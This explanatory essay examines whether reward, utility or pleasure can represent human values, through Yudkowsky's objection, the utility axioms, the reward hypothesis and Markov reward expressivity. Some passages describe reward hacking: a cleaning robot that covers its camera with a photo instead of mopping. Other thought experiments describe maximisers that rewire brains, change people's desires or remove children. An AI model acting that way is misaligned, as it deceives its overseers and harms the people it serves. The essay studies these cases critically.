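# Can reward explain human values? Utility, pleasure, moral intuitions and fun

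## Utility, reward, pleasure and value, and Yudkowsky's objection

Decision theory and the theory of machine learning both use a number to describe an agent's goals. Decision theorists call the number utility and use it to rank possible outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies trial and error, the number is called reward, and the agent receives it step by step as it acts. In both fields, an ideal agent always picks the act with the highest expected utility or reward. Economists and neuroscientists have also used utility and reward to describe people. Hedonists in philosophy hold a similar, older view that pleasure is the only thing people value for its own sake.

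When asked what they care about, people give a longer list: novelty, sympathy, freedom, love and fun. They also have moral intuitions, which are judgments of right and wrong made without conscious inference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that an ideal agent with a simple goal would not come to share the values on that list. He made this argument in blog posts from 2007 on and again in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). Here, a value is simple if a short computer program can specify it fully. Theorists call the length of the shortest such program Kolmogorov complexity.

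The scope of Yudkowsky's objection depends on whether it targets utility, reward or pleasure, which people conflate in everyday speech. The example of a single lunch shows how they differ.

### One lunch

Maria would most like soup at the corner restaurant with her father. A sandwich alone at home comes next, and no lunch at all comes last. A utility function gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, here 10, 6 and 0. The restaurant may be shut, in which case she will go without lunch, and she puts the chance that it is open at 0.8. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

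expected utility of going out = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Staying at home yields 6 for certain, which is less than the expected value of going out, so she goes out. If she put the chance at 0.5, going out would have an expected value of 5, and she would stay at home and eat the sandwich.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky builds an ideal decision-maker using only actions, outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. None of these describes how soup tastes or how Maria came to like her father's company. The same numbers would fit Maria whether she was cheerful or gloomy, and they would also fit a spreadsheet with no feelings at all.

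To talk about reward, we have to treat Maria as a learner. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), an essay that compares reinforcement learners with hedonistic utilitarians, divides a learning problem in the usual way into a policy (the rule for what to do in each situation), a reward signal and a value function. Reward is the number a learning agent receives at each step, and it changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose that when the soup reaches Maria's mouth, some signal in her nervous system strengthens whatever she did to get it there, and call the signal's size 1. The value function holds her learned values, which are her estimates of the future reward that follows from a situation or an act. The restaurant's sign has a learned value for her because she expects food to follow, even though the sign itself isn't food.

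Pleasure is how it feels to like the soup, as distinct from the drive to get it. The brain seems to handle the two somewhat separately. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) report an emerging view among neuroscientists that pleasure is a "pleasure gloss" that small regions of the brain, some of them in the ventral pallidum, add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. They attribute desire to the dopamine system. Maria may notice the difference when she keeps reaching for bread after she has mostly stopped enjoying it.

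A terminal value is something a person cares about for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something she cares about for what it brings. Maria wants the bus to come only because it will take her to lunch, so she would lose interest in it if she learned that the restaurant had burned down. Yudkowsky's own example is a shopper who takes his car keys back out of his pocket when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. Maria also wants her father to enjoy the outing, and she can want this for its own sake.

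Changing one detail of the lunch can affect some of the five notions and leave the others unchanged. If Maria has a head cold, the soup gives her little pleasure, but she may still rank lunch with her father first. If the restaurant hires a worse cook, the reward shrinks, but the restaurant's sign keeps a high learned value for several more visits. If her father hates the place but hides it well, her pleasure and reward may be the same as if he had liked it, but what she wanted for him has not happened.

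Muehlhauser and Helm take these differences to an extreme by imagining an immensely capable machine that is given one definition as its goal. A machine that maximises pleasure, as defined above, might rebuild human brains so that they add as much of it as possible to the experience of lying on the ground. A machine that maximises reward signals might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its own signal to the highest number it can hold. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of desires might change what people desire, if that is easier than satisfying the desires they already have. These are thought experiments, and nobody can say what such a machine would really do, but they show that someone who writes "what people want" into a formula has to choose among several quantities, and that the choice makes a large difference.

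### How a learned value changes

Reinforcement learning has a standard rule for revising learned values:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the reward obtained minus the reward expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the learner adds to its expected reward each time.

An animal repeatedly hears a bell and then receives a reward of 1. At first it does not expect a reward after the bell, so its estimate is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first pairing produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1 and raises the estimate to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises the estimate to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. The third raises it to 0.271. Each pairing closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate after n pairings is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is about 0.65 after ten pairings and passes 0.99 after 44. If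 the reward does not arrive the eleventh time, the error is about −0.65 and the estimate falls to about 0.59.

In longer chains of events, the learner adds the immediate reward to its estimate of the value of what comes next. Value therefore spreads back from the soup to the sign, and then to the street.

In the example, the reward stays at 1 while the prediction error shrinks towards 0, so an animal that fully expects its reward learns nothing more from it. Reward is therefore a different quantity from the signal that drives learning, though writers often use one word for both. The example also shows that learned value lags behind belief. If Maria hears that the restaurant has closed for good, the walk there immediately loses its instrumental value, because that depends on what she believes the walk will lead to. Under the update rule alone, the walk's learned value falls only as she makes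 the walk and finds the door locked. *Expected Utilitarianism* notes that some reinforcement learners also have an internal model of their environment. Such a learner could work out the consequence of the closure without making the trips.

### Reward received and the state of the world

Reward has so far been something that shapes a learner, but it can also be an ideal agent's goal. The best-known agent of that kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards any that its experience contradicts. At each step it picks the act with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls the agent rational in the sense that it tries to maximise its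 long-term future reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it.

In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) argues that in the real world reinforcement learning can define only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. He contrasts such agents with one that maximises a function of the state of the world, and much of the later argument relies on this distinction.

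Suppose a camera watches a kitchen floor and sends a cleaning robot a reward whenever the floor looks clean. If the robot maximises the reward it receives, it compares its options by the rewards they will bring. Pasting a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, if it can do that, scores as well as mopping and takes less effort. Researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading. A second robot has a utility function over the state of the kitchen. It can also predict that pasting up the photograph would leave a covered lens and a dirty floor, but its current utility function gives that state a low score, so it mops. The second robot may be no cleverer than the first, but it scores its options by the state of the kitchen they would produce rather than by the reward it would receive.

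Reward still has a practical advantage. A designer can send a reward signal without knowing how the agent represents the world. A utility function over states must take the agent's own representation as input, because the agent itself evaluates the function. If that representation is opaque, as in a neural network, nobody may know how to specify "clean floor" in it. Dewey proposes a value learner, an agent that starts without the utility function it is to maximise and learns it, provided that its designers have specified what counts as evidence.

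Later work has blurred the boundary somewhat. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to assign a utility to each possible history of its interaction with the environment instead of adding up rewards, which allows a much wider class of goals. But such a history is still a record of what the agent did and perceived, so the utility does not depend directly on the state of the floor.

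Dewey's claim is about agents that someone defines by what they maximise. Even if reward shaped Maria, that doesn't mean anyone wrote "maximise reward" into her, so we still have to find out whether her aims resemble the first robot's or the second's.

### The objection, step by step

With the terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. Theorists usually give ideal agents a simple goal.
2. An agent with a simple goal would not acquire human felt values as means to that goal.
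3. Human felt values do not reduce to one quantity such as pleasure.
4. Accounts that explain an agent by one maximised quantity, reward among them, therefore leave those values unexplained.

Yudkowsky presents the ideas behind the four steps separately, over four years, and usually when discussing how to design safe AI. No single text sets out the steps in this form.

Premise 1 comes from *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), where Yudkowsky complains of people who offer him "the amazingly simple utility function" that is all a superintelligence needs. He writes that a utility function can contain any number of terms, and he expects the human one to contain a great many. Compressing human morality into a simple function, he argues, would be like compressing a large computer file to ten bits. An addendum limits the post's subject to why simple utility functions fail to compress human values. Yudkowsky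 therefore accepts utility functions as a format but denies that the human one is short. Taking him to reject utility theory misreads him, and showing that a utility function can represent any consistent set of preferences does not answer him.

The premise is only partly true of AIXI. The instruction to maximise total reward is very short, but the source of the rewards may be any computable process. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, says only that AIXI begins by treating simpler reward functions as exponentially more probable. If a human teacher hands out the rewards, the instruction is still short, but what it tells AIXI to maximise is complicated.

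In the 2011 paper, Yudkowsky applies this objection to what he calls Friendly AI, the problem of making sure that a self-improving and eventually superintelligent system turns out well. He writes that people who first meet the problem tend either to propose a simple design they think will suffice or to reply that constraining one's creations is wrong or unnecessary. He thinks the problem can be solved, but not simply, and recommends that designers have the system learn and inherit human values in detail, as a basis for further reflection. The published paper is much shorter than the full version, in which he adds that most randomly chosen utility functions would lead to sterile, boring futures.

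In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and take it as their reward. Yudkowsky replied with what became one of his stock examples, a fable in which a superintelligence covers the world with tiny smiling faces. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) relays the answer of Hibbard and others, that a machine which reduced happiness to a count of smileys would hardly deserve to be called intelligent. That answer works if intelligence includes good judgment about goals, but Muehlhauser and Helm use the word to mean skill at reaching them, so a machine can be very intelligent in their sense and still have a trivial goal. Another objection is that hardly anyone now believes trivial goals would be enough, and that even Hibbard had something complicated in mind which he described badly. This counts somewhat against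 the word "usually" in premise 1, but doesn't affect premises 2 and 3.

Yudkowsky argues for premise 2 in three posts from January 2009. His usual example is the paperclip maximiser, whose utility function *In Praise of Boredom* describes as having "a single term compactly defined", the number of paperclips. Such an agent would explore only as much as helps it make paperclips, so it would not need the human dislike of repetition. *Sympathetic Minds* argues that it would not need sympathy either, because it can predict people by modelling them as it models any other part of its environment, without feeling what they feel. *Value is Fragile* extends the claim to the vast majority of possible expected utility maximisers. Hutter, on the other side of the debate, leaves open in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether a pure reward maximiser would be curious enough without extra reward for curiosity,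 and whether it would be friendly or psychopathic.

Premise 3 appears most directly in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), where Yudkowsky says that he would refuse pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and concludes that he has many terminal values, none of them strictly reducible to any other. *Fake Utility Functions* adds that a mother does not work out her love for her daughter from a more basic principle, and that parental, filial and romantic love were not derived from one another. LessWrong, the forum that grew up around these posts, has a reference entry on *complexity of value* that states the thesis generally and calls terminal values the human equivalent of a utility function.

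The step to 4 is the weakest. Yudkowsky comes closest to it in *Value is Fragile*, where he writes that human values "do not emerge in all possible minds". That could be true even if reward explains how they emerged in human minds. Premise 2 is about ideal agents that calculate the best means to a fixed goal, whereas a theory of reward learning is about creatures whose dispositions change with experience. Yudkowsky draws this distinction himself. In *Sympathetic Minds* he calls happiness an idiom of reinforcement learning and says that a paperclip maximiser feels none when it makes a paperclip; it just takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* also mentions in passing the human reward system and its reinforcement architecture. His own view thus gives reward a part in human psychology, and an argument from 1, 2 and 3 to 4 needs some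 further reason to think that part is small.

### What "explain" could mean

Much of the disagreement over step 4 comes from the word "explains". Someone who says that reward explains human values may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether human values can be written as a single number to be maximised is a question about representation. The answer could be yes even for a person with a thousand unrelated terminal values, as long as her preferences are consistent enough. The question bears on premise 1 because the format in which values are written is separate from how simple those values are. It bears on premise 3 only if "reduce to one quantity" means no more than "fit on one scale".

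The causal question is whether reward produced human values, both through learning within a lifetime and through the evolution that determined what a nervous system finds rewarding. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that the human brain produces sexual pleasure whether or not reproduction is likely. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it left people with drives that are not about genes. Researchers who study reward can agree with this. *Value Internalization* (2024), a study of how learners take over values from social approval, holds that natural selection probably shaped both the rewards people get from outside and those they supply themselves, such as the appeal of play or the warm glow of helping. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, goes further and treats fun as a reward for learning. The causal question bears on the inference to 4 and also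 on premise 2, because values that an ideal planner would never adopt as means might still develop in a creature that learns by reward.

Reward may have taught Maria to care for her father, through years of meals and conversation, but what she now cares about may be her father rather than the reward. This distinction bears on premises 3 and 4. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky replies to a philosopher who thinks that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind. In the example they discuss, a mother pushes her son out of the path of a truck and dies. The philosopher says she did it because of the importance she felt in that choice. Yudkowsky answers that this confuses the expected utility of the act with the utility of the outcome. Her mental states did cause the act, as they cause every act, and she had to imagine her son alive in order to choose it. But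 she was trying to bring about a future in which he lived, and she would not have accepted in exchange a future in which she merely believed he did. The argument shows that "it was about her brain" does not follow from "her brain caused it". Whether people do in fact prefer the outcome to the belief has to be settled by evidence about what they choose.

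## What a single number can and cannot represent

The example of Maria's lunch assigned utilities of 10, 6 and 0 to her three outcomes, which assumed that such numbers exist. They exist only if her preferences are consistent enough. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how consistent preferences over lotteries have to be. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Walking to a restaurant that may be shut is a lottery, and the sandwich at home is a lottery with only one outcome.

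### The four axioms

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the conditions as four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, Maria either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
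4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks every lottery as she does, by its expected utility. In outline, the proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every outcome in between has a break-even probability, which becomes its utility. By independence, Maria can replace each outcome in a lottery with its break-even gamble without changing how much she likes the lottery. Every lottery is then equivalent to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best is the lottery's expected utility.

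The sandwich has a utility of 0.6 on this scale, which means that Maria is indifferent between getting the sandwich for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.6 chance of lunch with her father and a 0.4 chance of no lunch. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the choices they describe, so 25, 17 and 5 describe her as well as 10, 6 and 0. There is therefore no fact about how many units of utility a lunch contains, or about whether a lunch with a utility of zero is bad.

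In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) likewise argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies which preferences it stands for. *Expected Utilitarianism* compares reward maximisers with hedonists, but the comparison doesn't carry over to utility, because a person can satisfy the four axioms without feeling, computing or seeking the number that describes her.

### Why a fit explains little

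Almost any behaviour has a utility function if outcomes are described finely enough. Suppose Maria chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over chocolate, and chocolate over an apple. These choices are circular, so they violate transitivity. But if we count "an apple when the alternative was a banana" and "an apple when the alternative was chocolate" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other foods, her three choices involve six different outcomes. A utility function that gives 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each she rejected then fits her choices.

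A reward function can be constructed even more simply for any rule that assigns acts to situations. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) does this in a proof by giving a reward of 0 to acts that follow the rule and −1 to all others. Anyone who follows the rule then gets the highest possible total. A man who touches every lamp-post on his way to work maximises a reward of this kind, and so does a saint. The reward function only restates the behaviour, so it predicts nothing that we did not already know from watching.

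Different rewards can also fit the same behaviour. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself for each day she beats the previous day's time. If there is no penalty for slowing down, her best strategy is to slow down and speed up again for ever. In 1999 the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues identified which additions to a reward function avoid this problem. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward at each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. When these additions are totalled, the intermediate potentials cancel out, so every strategy's total changes by the same amount and the best strategy stays best. Since the potentials can be anything, infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which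 makes it harder to infer a person's values from what she does.

Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that reward maximisation, as used in economic models, is a poor account of entrepreneurs. Most innovators gain little from their innovations, so a theorist who wants to explain their behaviour by reward has to add "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to the payoff. Glukhov writes that it then seems impossible to identify what entrepreneurs are maximising. A milder and seemingly safer conclusion is that a reward function can explain something if the theorist fits it to some choices and then uses it to predict others, or if it is much shorter than the record of behaviour it fits. Yudkowsky denies only that a short function exists, so one extended to fit every choice is no evidence against him.

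### Rights before welfare

Some orderly preferences have no utility function. Suppose a judge scores societies on respect for rights and on welfare, where each score can be any real number from 0 to 1. The judge ranks societies by their rights scores and considers welfare only when those scores are equal. Mathematicians call this ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of real numbers can represent such a ranking.

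Suppose, for contradiction, that a utility function u does represent the judge's ranking.

1. Fix a score for rights, r. The judge prefers the society (r, 1) to the society (r, 0), so u(r, 1) is greater than u(r, 0). Between these two utilities lies an interval of positive length.
2. Take a higher score for rights, r′. The judge prefers even (r′, 0) to (r, 1), so the whole interval for r′ lies above the whole interval for r. No two intervals overlap.
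3. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction, that is, a rational number. Pick one from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, each score for rights gets a fraction of its own.
4. There are too few fractions for this. Fractions can be arranged in a list, first, second, third and so on, and Cantor proved that the real numbers from 0 to 1 cannot. So u does not exist.

Shakerinava and colleagues point out that a square contains exactly as many points as a line, so each point in the square can have its own number. The difficulty is preserving the points' order.

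If rights come in steps, a large weight does the job. With eleven levels of rights, from 0 to 10, and welfare in whole numbers from 0 to 100, the judge can use

utility = 101 × rights + welfare

If one step of rights is worth 101 and welfare can differ by at most 100, no gain in welfare can outweigh a step of rights. In general, the weight on rights has to exceed the largest possible difference in welfare divided by the smallest possible difference in rights. If rights vary on a continuum, there is no smallest difference, so no weight is large enough. But people and courts probably distinguish only finitely many degrees of respect for a right, so when outcomes are certain, Debreu's proof may matter less for ethics than for mathematics.

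Risk makes the problem harder to dismiss, because three outcomes are then enough. Let a good day have utility 1, an ordinary day 0, and a violation of somebody's rights −M, where M is as large as you like. Now suppose that the judge will not accept any chance of a violation, however small, in exchange for a better day. A gamble with probability p of a violation and a good day otherwise has the expected utility

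(1 − p) × 1 − p × M

This is greater than 0 whenever p is below 1/(M + 1). If M is 999,999, the function ranks the gamble above an ordinary day whenever the chance of a violation is below one in a million. The judge rejects that gamble, and a larger M only lowers the probability below which the function and the judge disagree. Shakerinava and colleagues call the judge's attitude Safety First and show that it breaks the continuity axiom. They build on a 1954 theorem by the mathematician Melvin Hausner, which shows that if a person's preferences satisfy the other three axioms, she can still maximise expected utility, but her utilities are lists of numbers, which she compares from the first entry onwards. The judge needs two numbers, first the chance of avoiding a violation and then the expected welfare.

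Few people live by Safety First. Anyone who drives to lunch accepts a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, so a finite weight on lives may fit their behavior even if they say lives have infinite value. Experiments can test whether people make such trade-offs consistently in their moral judgments.

Other moral rules set a cap. A health official might want as much welfare as possible with at most one expected death. Plan A brings 10 units of welfare and one expected death, and plan B brings 20 units and two expected deaths, so she chooses A. If a coin flip decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or nothing happens, A brings 5 expected units and half an expected death, while B brings 10 expected units and one expected death. Both now satisfy the cap, so she switches to B. This violates independence, because the coin flip adds the same chance of nothing happening to both plans and so should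 not change her choice.

Many budgets, quotas and safety standards cap an average, as the official's rule does. One may still think that the official is confused, since the coin makes plan B no safer if it goes ahead. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case of the same kind and concludes that goals with such constraints do not always fit its notion of a goal. That means we have to give up either the cap or the single number.

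### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis. It states, as Taha reports it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, that we can usefully describe every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single signal, the reward, which the agent receives at each step.

The claim that a reward can represent human values is different from a later claim about abilities. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. In one of their examples, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness must learn to see, to remember where the utensils are, and even to persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could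 also get rid of the children, and that a designer would have to supply the prohibitions from outside. This is consistent with the claim about abilities, since getting rid of the children would also take considerable ability, but it shows that *Reward is enough* could be true even if nobody ever managed to write down human values as a reward.

Sutton's hypothesis is the one about representation, and Bowling and colleagues found the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. They count one policy as better than another if, from some point in time on, it always produces the better lottery. Given the four axioms, every history has a utility, so a designer can satisfy the hypothesis trivially by defining the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes. These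 rewards add up correctly for any preferences that satisfy the axioms. However, such a reward may depend on the entire history, which no bounded agent could keep track of.

The interesting case is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, meaning the current observation and act. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists for a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t at the front of two histories, A and B. Under the fifth axiom, the difference in value between the two histories shrinks by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on t alone. The utility of a history then has the form

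utility of (t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × utility of h

where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is the rest of the history. An early step can add something of its own, and it can make everything afterwards matter less. But it can't reverse the order of what comes afterwards.

A promise can reverse a person's preference. Suppose Maria would rather read on Sunday than visit her father, but would rather visit him if she has promised to. Multiplying the difference in value between the two Sundays by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot represent this change, because it cannot make a positive difference negative. Gratitude and taking turns work the same way. Much of ordinary morality depends on who did what earlier, which a reward for the latest step alone cannot represent.

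Even preferences that ignore the past cannot always be represented as a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, found that such preferences may require a multiplier like γ(t) as well as a reward, and that the plain sum is enough only under a further axiom. Critics of the hypothesis now tend to accept the mathematics and argue about its scope. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), for instance, argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed process from the one the hypothesis was meant to describe, without contesting the hypothesis on its own terms.

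### Left everywhere or right everywhere

The smallest goal that a Markov reward cannot express needs only two states and two actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) presents it as an abstract puzzle, which can easily be restated as a traffic convention. A driver alternates between two roads, High Street and Mill Road, and can keep left or right on each. Morally, it doesn't matter which side she picks, as long as she picks the same one on both roads. Of the four possible policies, left-left and right-right are therefore equally good, and left-right and right-left are bad.

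We look for a reward that depends only on the current road and the current side, and under which the two good policies are exactly the best ones. Let H(left) and H(right) be the rewards on High Street and M(left) and M(right) the rewards on Mill Road, and let γ be the factor by which the driver discounts each further step. She starts on High Street and the roads alternate, so up to a common factor the total rewards are:

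- left-left: H(left) + γM(left)
- right-right: H(right) + γM(right)
- left-right: H(left) + γM(right)
- right-left: H(right) + γM(left)

The first two lines have the same sum as the last two, because both sums contain the same four terms. So the good policies cannot each earn more than both bad ones, since the first sum would then be larger. If the two good policies tie for the best total, the bad ones must tie with them, because neither can exceed that total and their sum is twice that total.

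Two examples show what goes wrong. If the driver gets a reward of 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right, left-left comes out best but right-right comes out worst. If she gets 1 for either side, all four policies tie.

Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount, or how the driver moves between the roads, does not help. Their account of when a reward exists gives a more general reason. If a reward separates good policies from bad ones, you must be able to change any good policy into any other, one state's act at a time, without passing through a bad policy. Changing left-left to right-right this way passes through a policy of driving on the left of one road and the right of the other, which is bad.

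"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some goals in some environments have no Markov reward. Abel and Ho restate this informally as though every finite environment had such a goal, which is too strong. On a single road where the only choice is direction, a reward can express every goal: "left", "right" or "either". The paper also gives an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. Abel and his colleagues used it to estimate how often no such reward exists, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They caution that these trends may be peculiar to their environments.

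Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of their fifth axiom. On Mill Road, it is better to keep to whichever side was chosen on High Street. The first choice therefore changes the ranking of the later options, as Maria's promise did.

Adding one bit of memory to the state fixes the problem. The state then records both the road and the side on which the driver last drove. She gets a reward of 1 for staying on that side and 0 for switching. On the first stretch, when there is nothing to remember, she gets 1 for either side. The drivers with the highest total reward are then exactly those who choose a side at the start and keep to it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using failures of this kind as a diagnostic, since the description of the state may be leaving something out when no reward expresses the goal.

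Computer scientists have several general methods for turning a reward that depends on history into an ordinary one. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an early method, which attaches rewards to formulas about the past and automatically enlarges the state to include what the formulas refer to. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) developed another in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, which Bowling and colleagues cite as resolving the two-state case. A third method uses a reward machine, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains is a small device with a fixed number of internal states that keeps just enough memory for the conversion. The fixed number of states limits what the machine can remember. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, note that reward machines typically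 cannot count, and propose a richer language that can. A rule such as "return as many favours as you have received" would need that language, since there is no limit to how many favours one may receive.

Adding memory to the state always helps a reward fit preferences. If the state includes the whole history, the trivial reward described earlier fits every preference that satisfies the four axioms. A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer the driving example by adding one bit of memory, but answering every example by adding more memory leaves a hypothesis that excludes hardly anything.

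A single number also has trouble representing a preference for chance. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because a mixture of acts never earns more than the best act in it. The same holds for utility. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally, and a doctor thinks it better to toss a coin than simply to hand the kidney to either of them. If the two outcomes have equal utility, the toss has that utility too. The doctor can represent her preference by counting "received the kidney after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. That seems reasonable here because she cares about fairness, but redescribing outcomes also removed Maria's circular preferences over fruit and chocolate.

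*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many formal languages for specifying objectives. It finds that Markov rewards and linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, can each express a ranking of policies that the other cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be specified by a reward made up of several numbers. The driver's problem can therefore be solved with either one extra bit of memory or more than one score.

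### Goods that resist comparison

Completeness is the axiom that philosophers have attacked most. Suppose that Maria, at twenty, hesitated between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, and that a slightly better salary for lawyers wouldn't have settled the matter. Then she wasn't exactly indifferent, because the raise would have tipped the balance, yet she preferred neither career. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurable goods, meaning that it is neither true that one is better nor true that they are equally good. Ruth Chang argues that some such goods are still comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

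No utility function can represent Maria's attitude, however one describes it, and showing this takes only three outcomes, whereas Debreu's argument needed a continuum. If the lawyer's life and the clarinettist's life had the same number, the lawyer's life with a higher salary would have a larger number than the clarinettist's, and Maria would prefer it. If the two numbers differed, she would already prefer one of the original lives to the other.

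In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to the reward hypothesis, the third of their dogmas, on the grounds that some goals may not be comparable. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on one scale, and they borrow Chang's remark that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. Writing down a reward function rules out incomparable goals from the start. The three do not reject the hypothesis, but they ask researchers to know what they give up when they choose a reward function and to consider other ways of expressing goals.

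One reply is that people do choose careers, and a number can record the choice. But someone who has to choose may pick one life without thinking it better. Another reply is that one life would be better for Maria, and she hesitates because she can't tell which. If so, a complete ranking may exist, but we could not infer it from her present preferences. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped the completeness assumption and kept a weaker kind of utility function. It still gives a preferred lottery a higher number, but a lottery can have a higher number without being preferred, so we can't tell from the function alone where Maria hesitates.

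*Three Dogmas* also discusses independence, which has a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of one million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of five million, and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function for money can produce both preferences.

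Bowling and colleagues answer such evidence by separating goals from behaviour. Someone can have a consistent goal and still reason badly about how to reach it. That seems right for an engineer specifying a machine's goal. It is less helpful as an account of people, because somebody then has to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences express her values and which are mistakes, and the axioms don't settle that.

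### Valuing one thing because of another

Even a utility function that fits a person's preferences perfectly may leave out why she has them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can show that she prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, and being free of flu to having it, but not that she values the vaccination because she values being free of flu.

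He proposes to compute the value of an outcome in two parts:

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other things she values

Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −50 and not having it a value of 0, and she thinks her chance of catching it is 0.3 without the vaccine and 0.1 with it. Vaccination raises her expected value from −15 to −5, a gain of 10. If the sore arm has an intrinsic value of −1, the vaccination is worth 9 to her. Then a doctor tells her she is already immune. The gain falls to 0, the vaccination is worth −1, and she declines it. An observer who had recorded only that vaccination was worth 9 to her would have no reason to expect her to decline.

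De Font-Reaulx thinks that researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour make this worse by treating utility as reward. They see Miriam choose the vaccine and conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding, but they have measured a learned value, like that of Maria's restaurant sign. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar complaint about engineering and goes further. It recommends that designers drop the reward function altogether and keep goals, constraints and the model of the world as separate parts, arguing that maximising reward makes it impossible to interpret what a system is doing.

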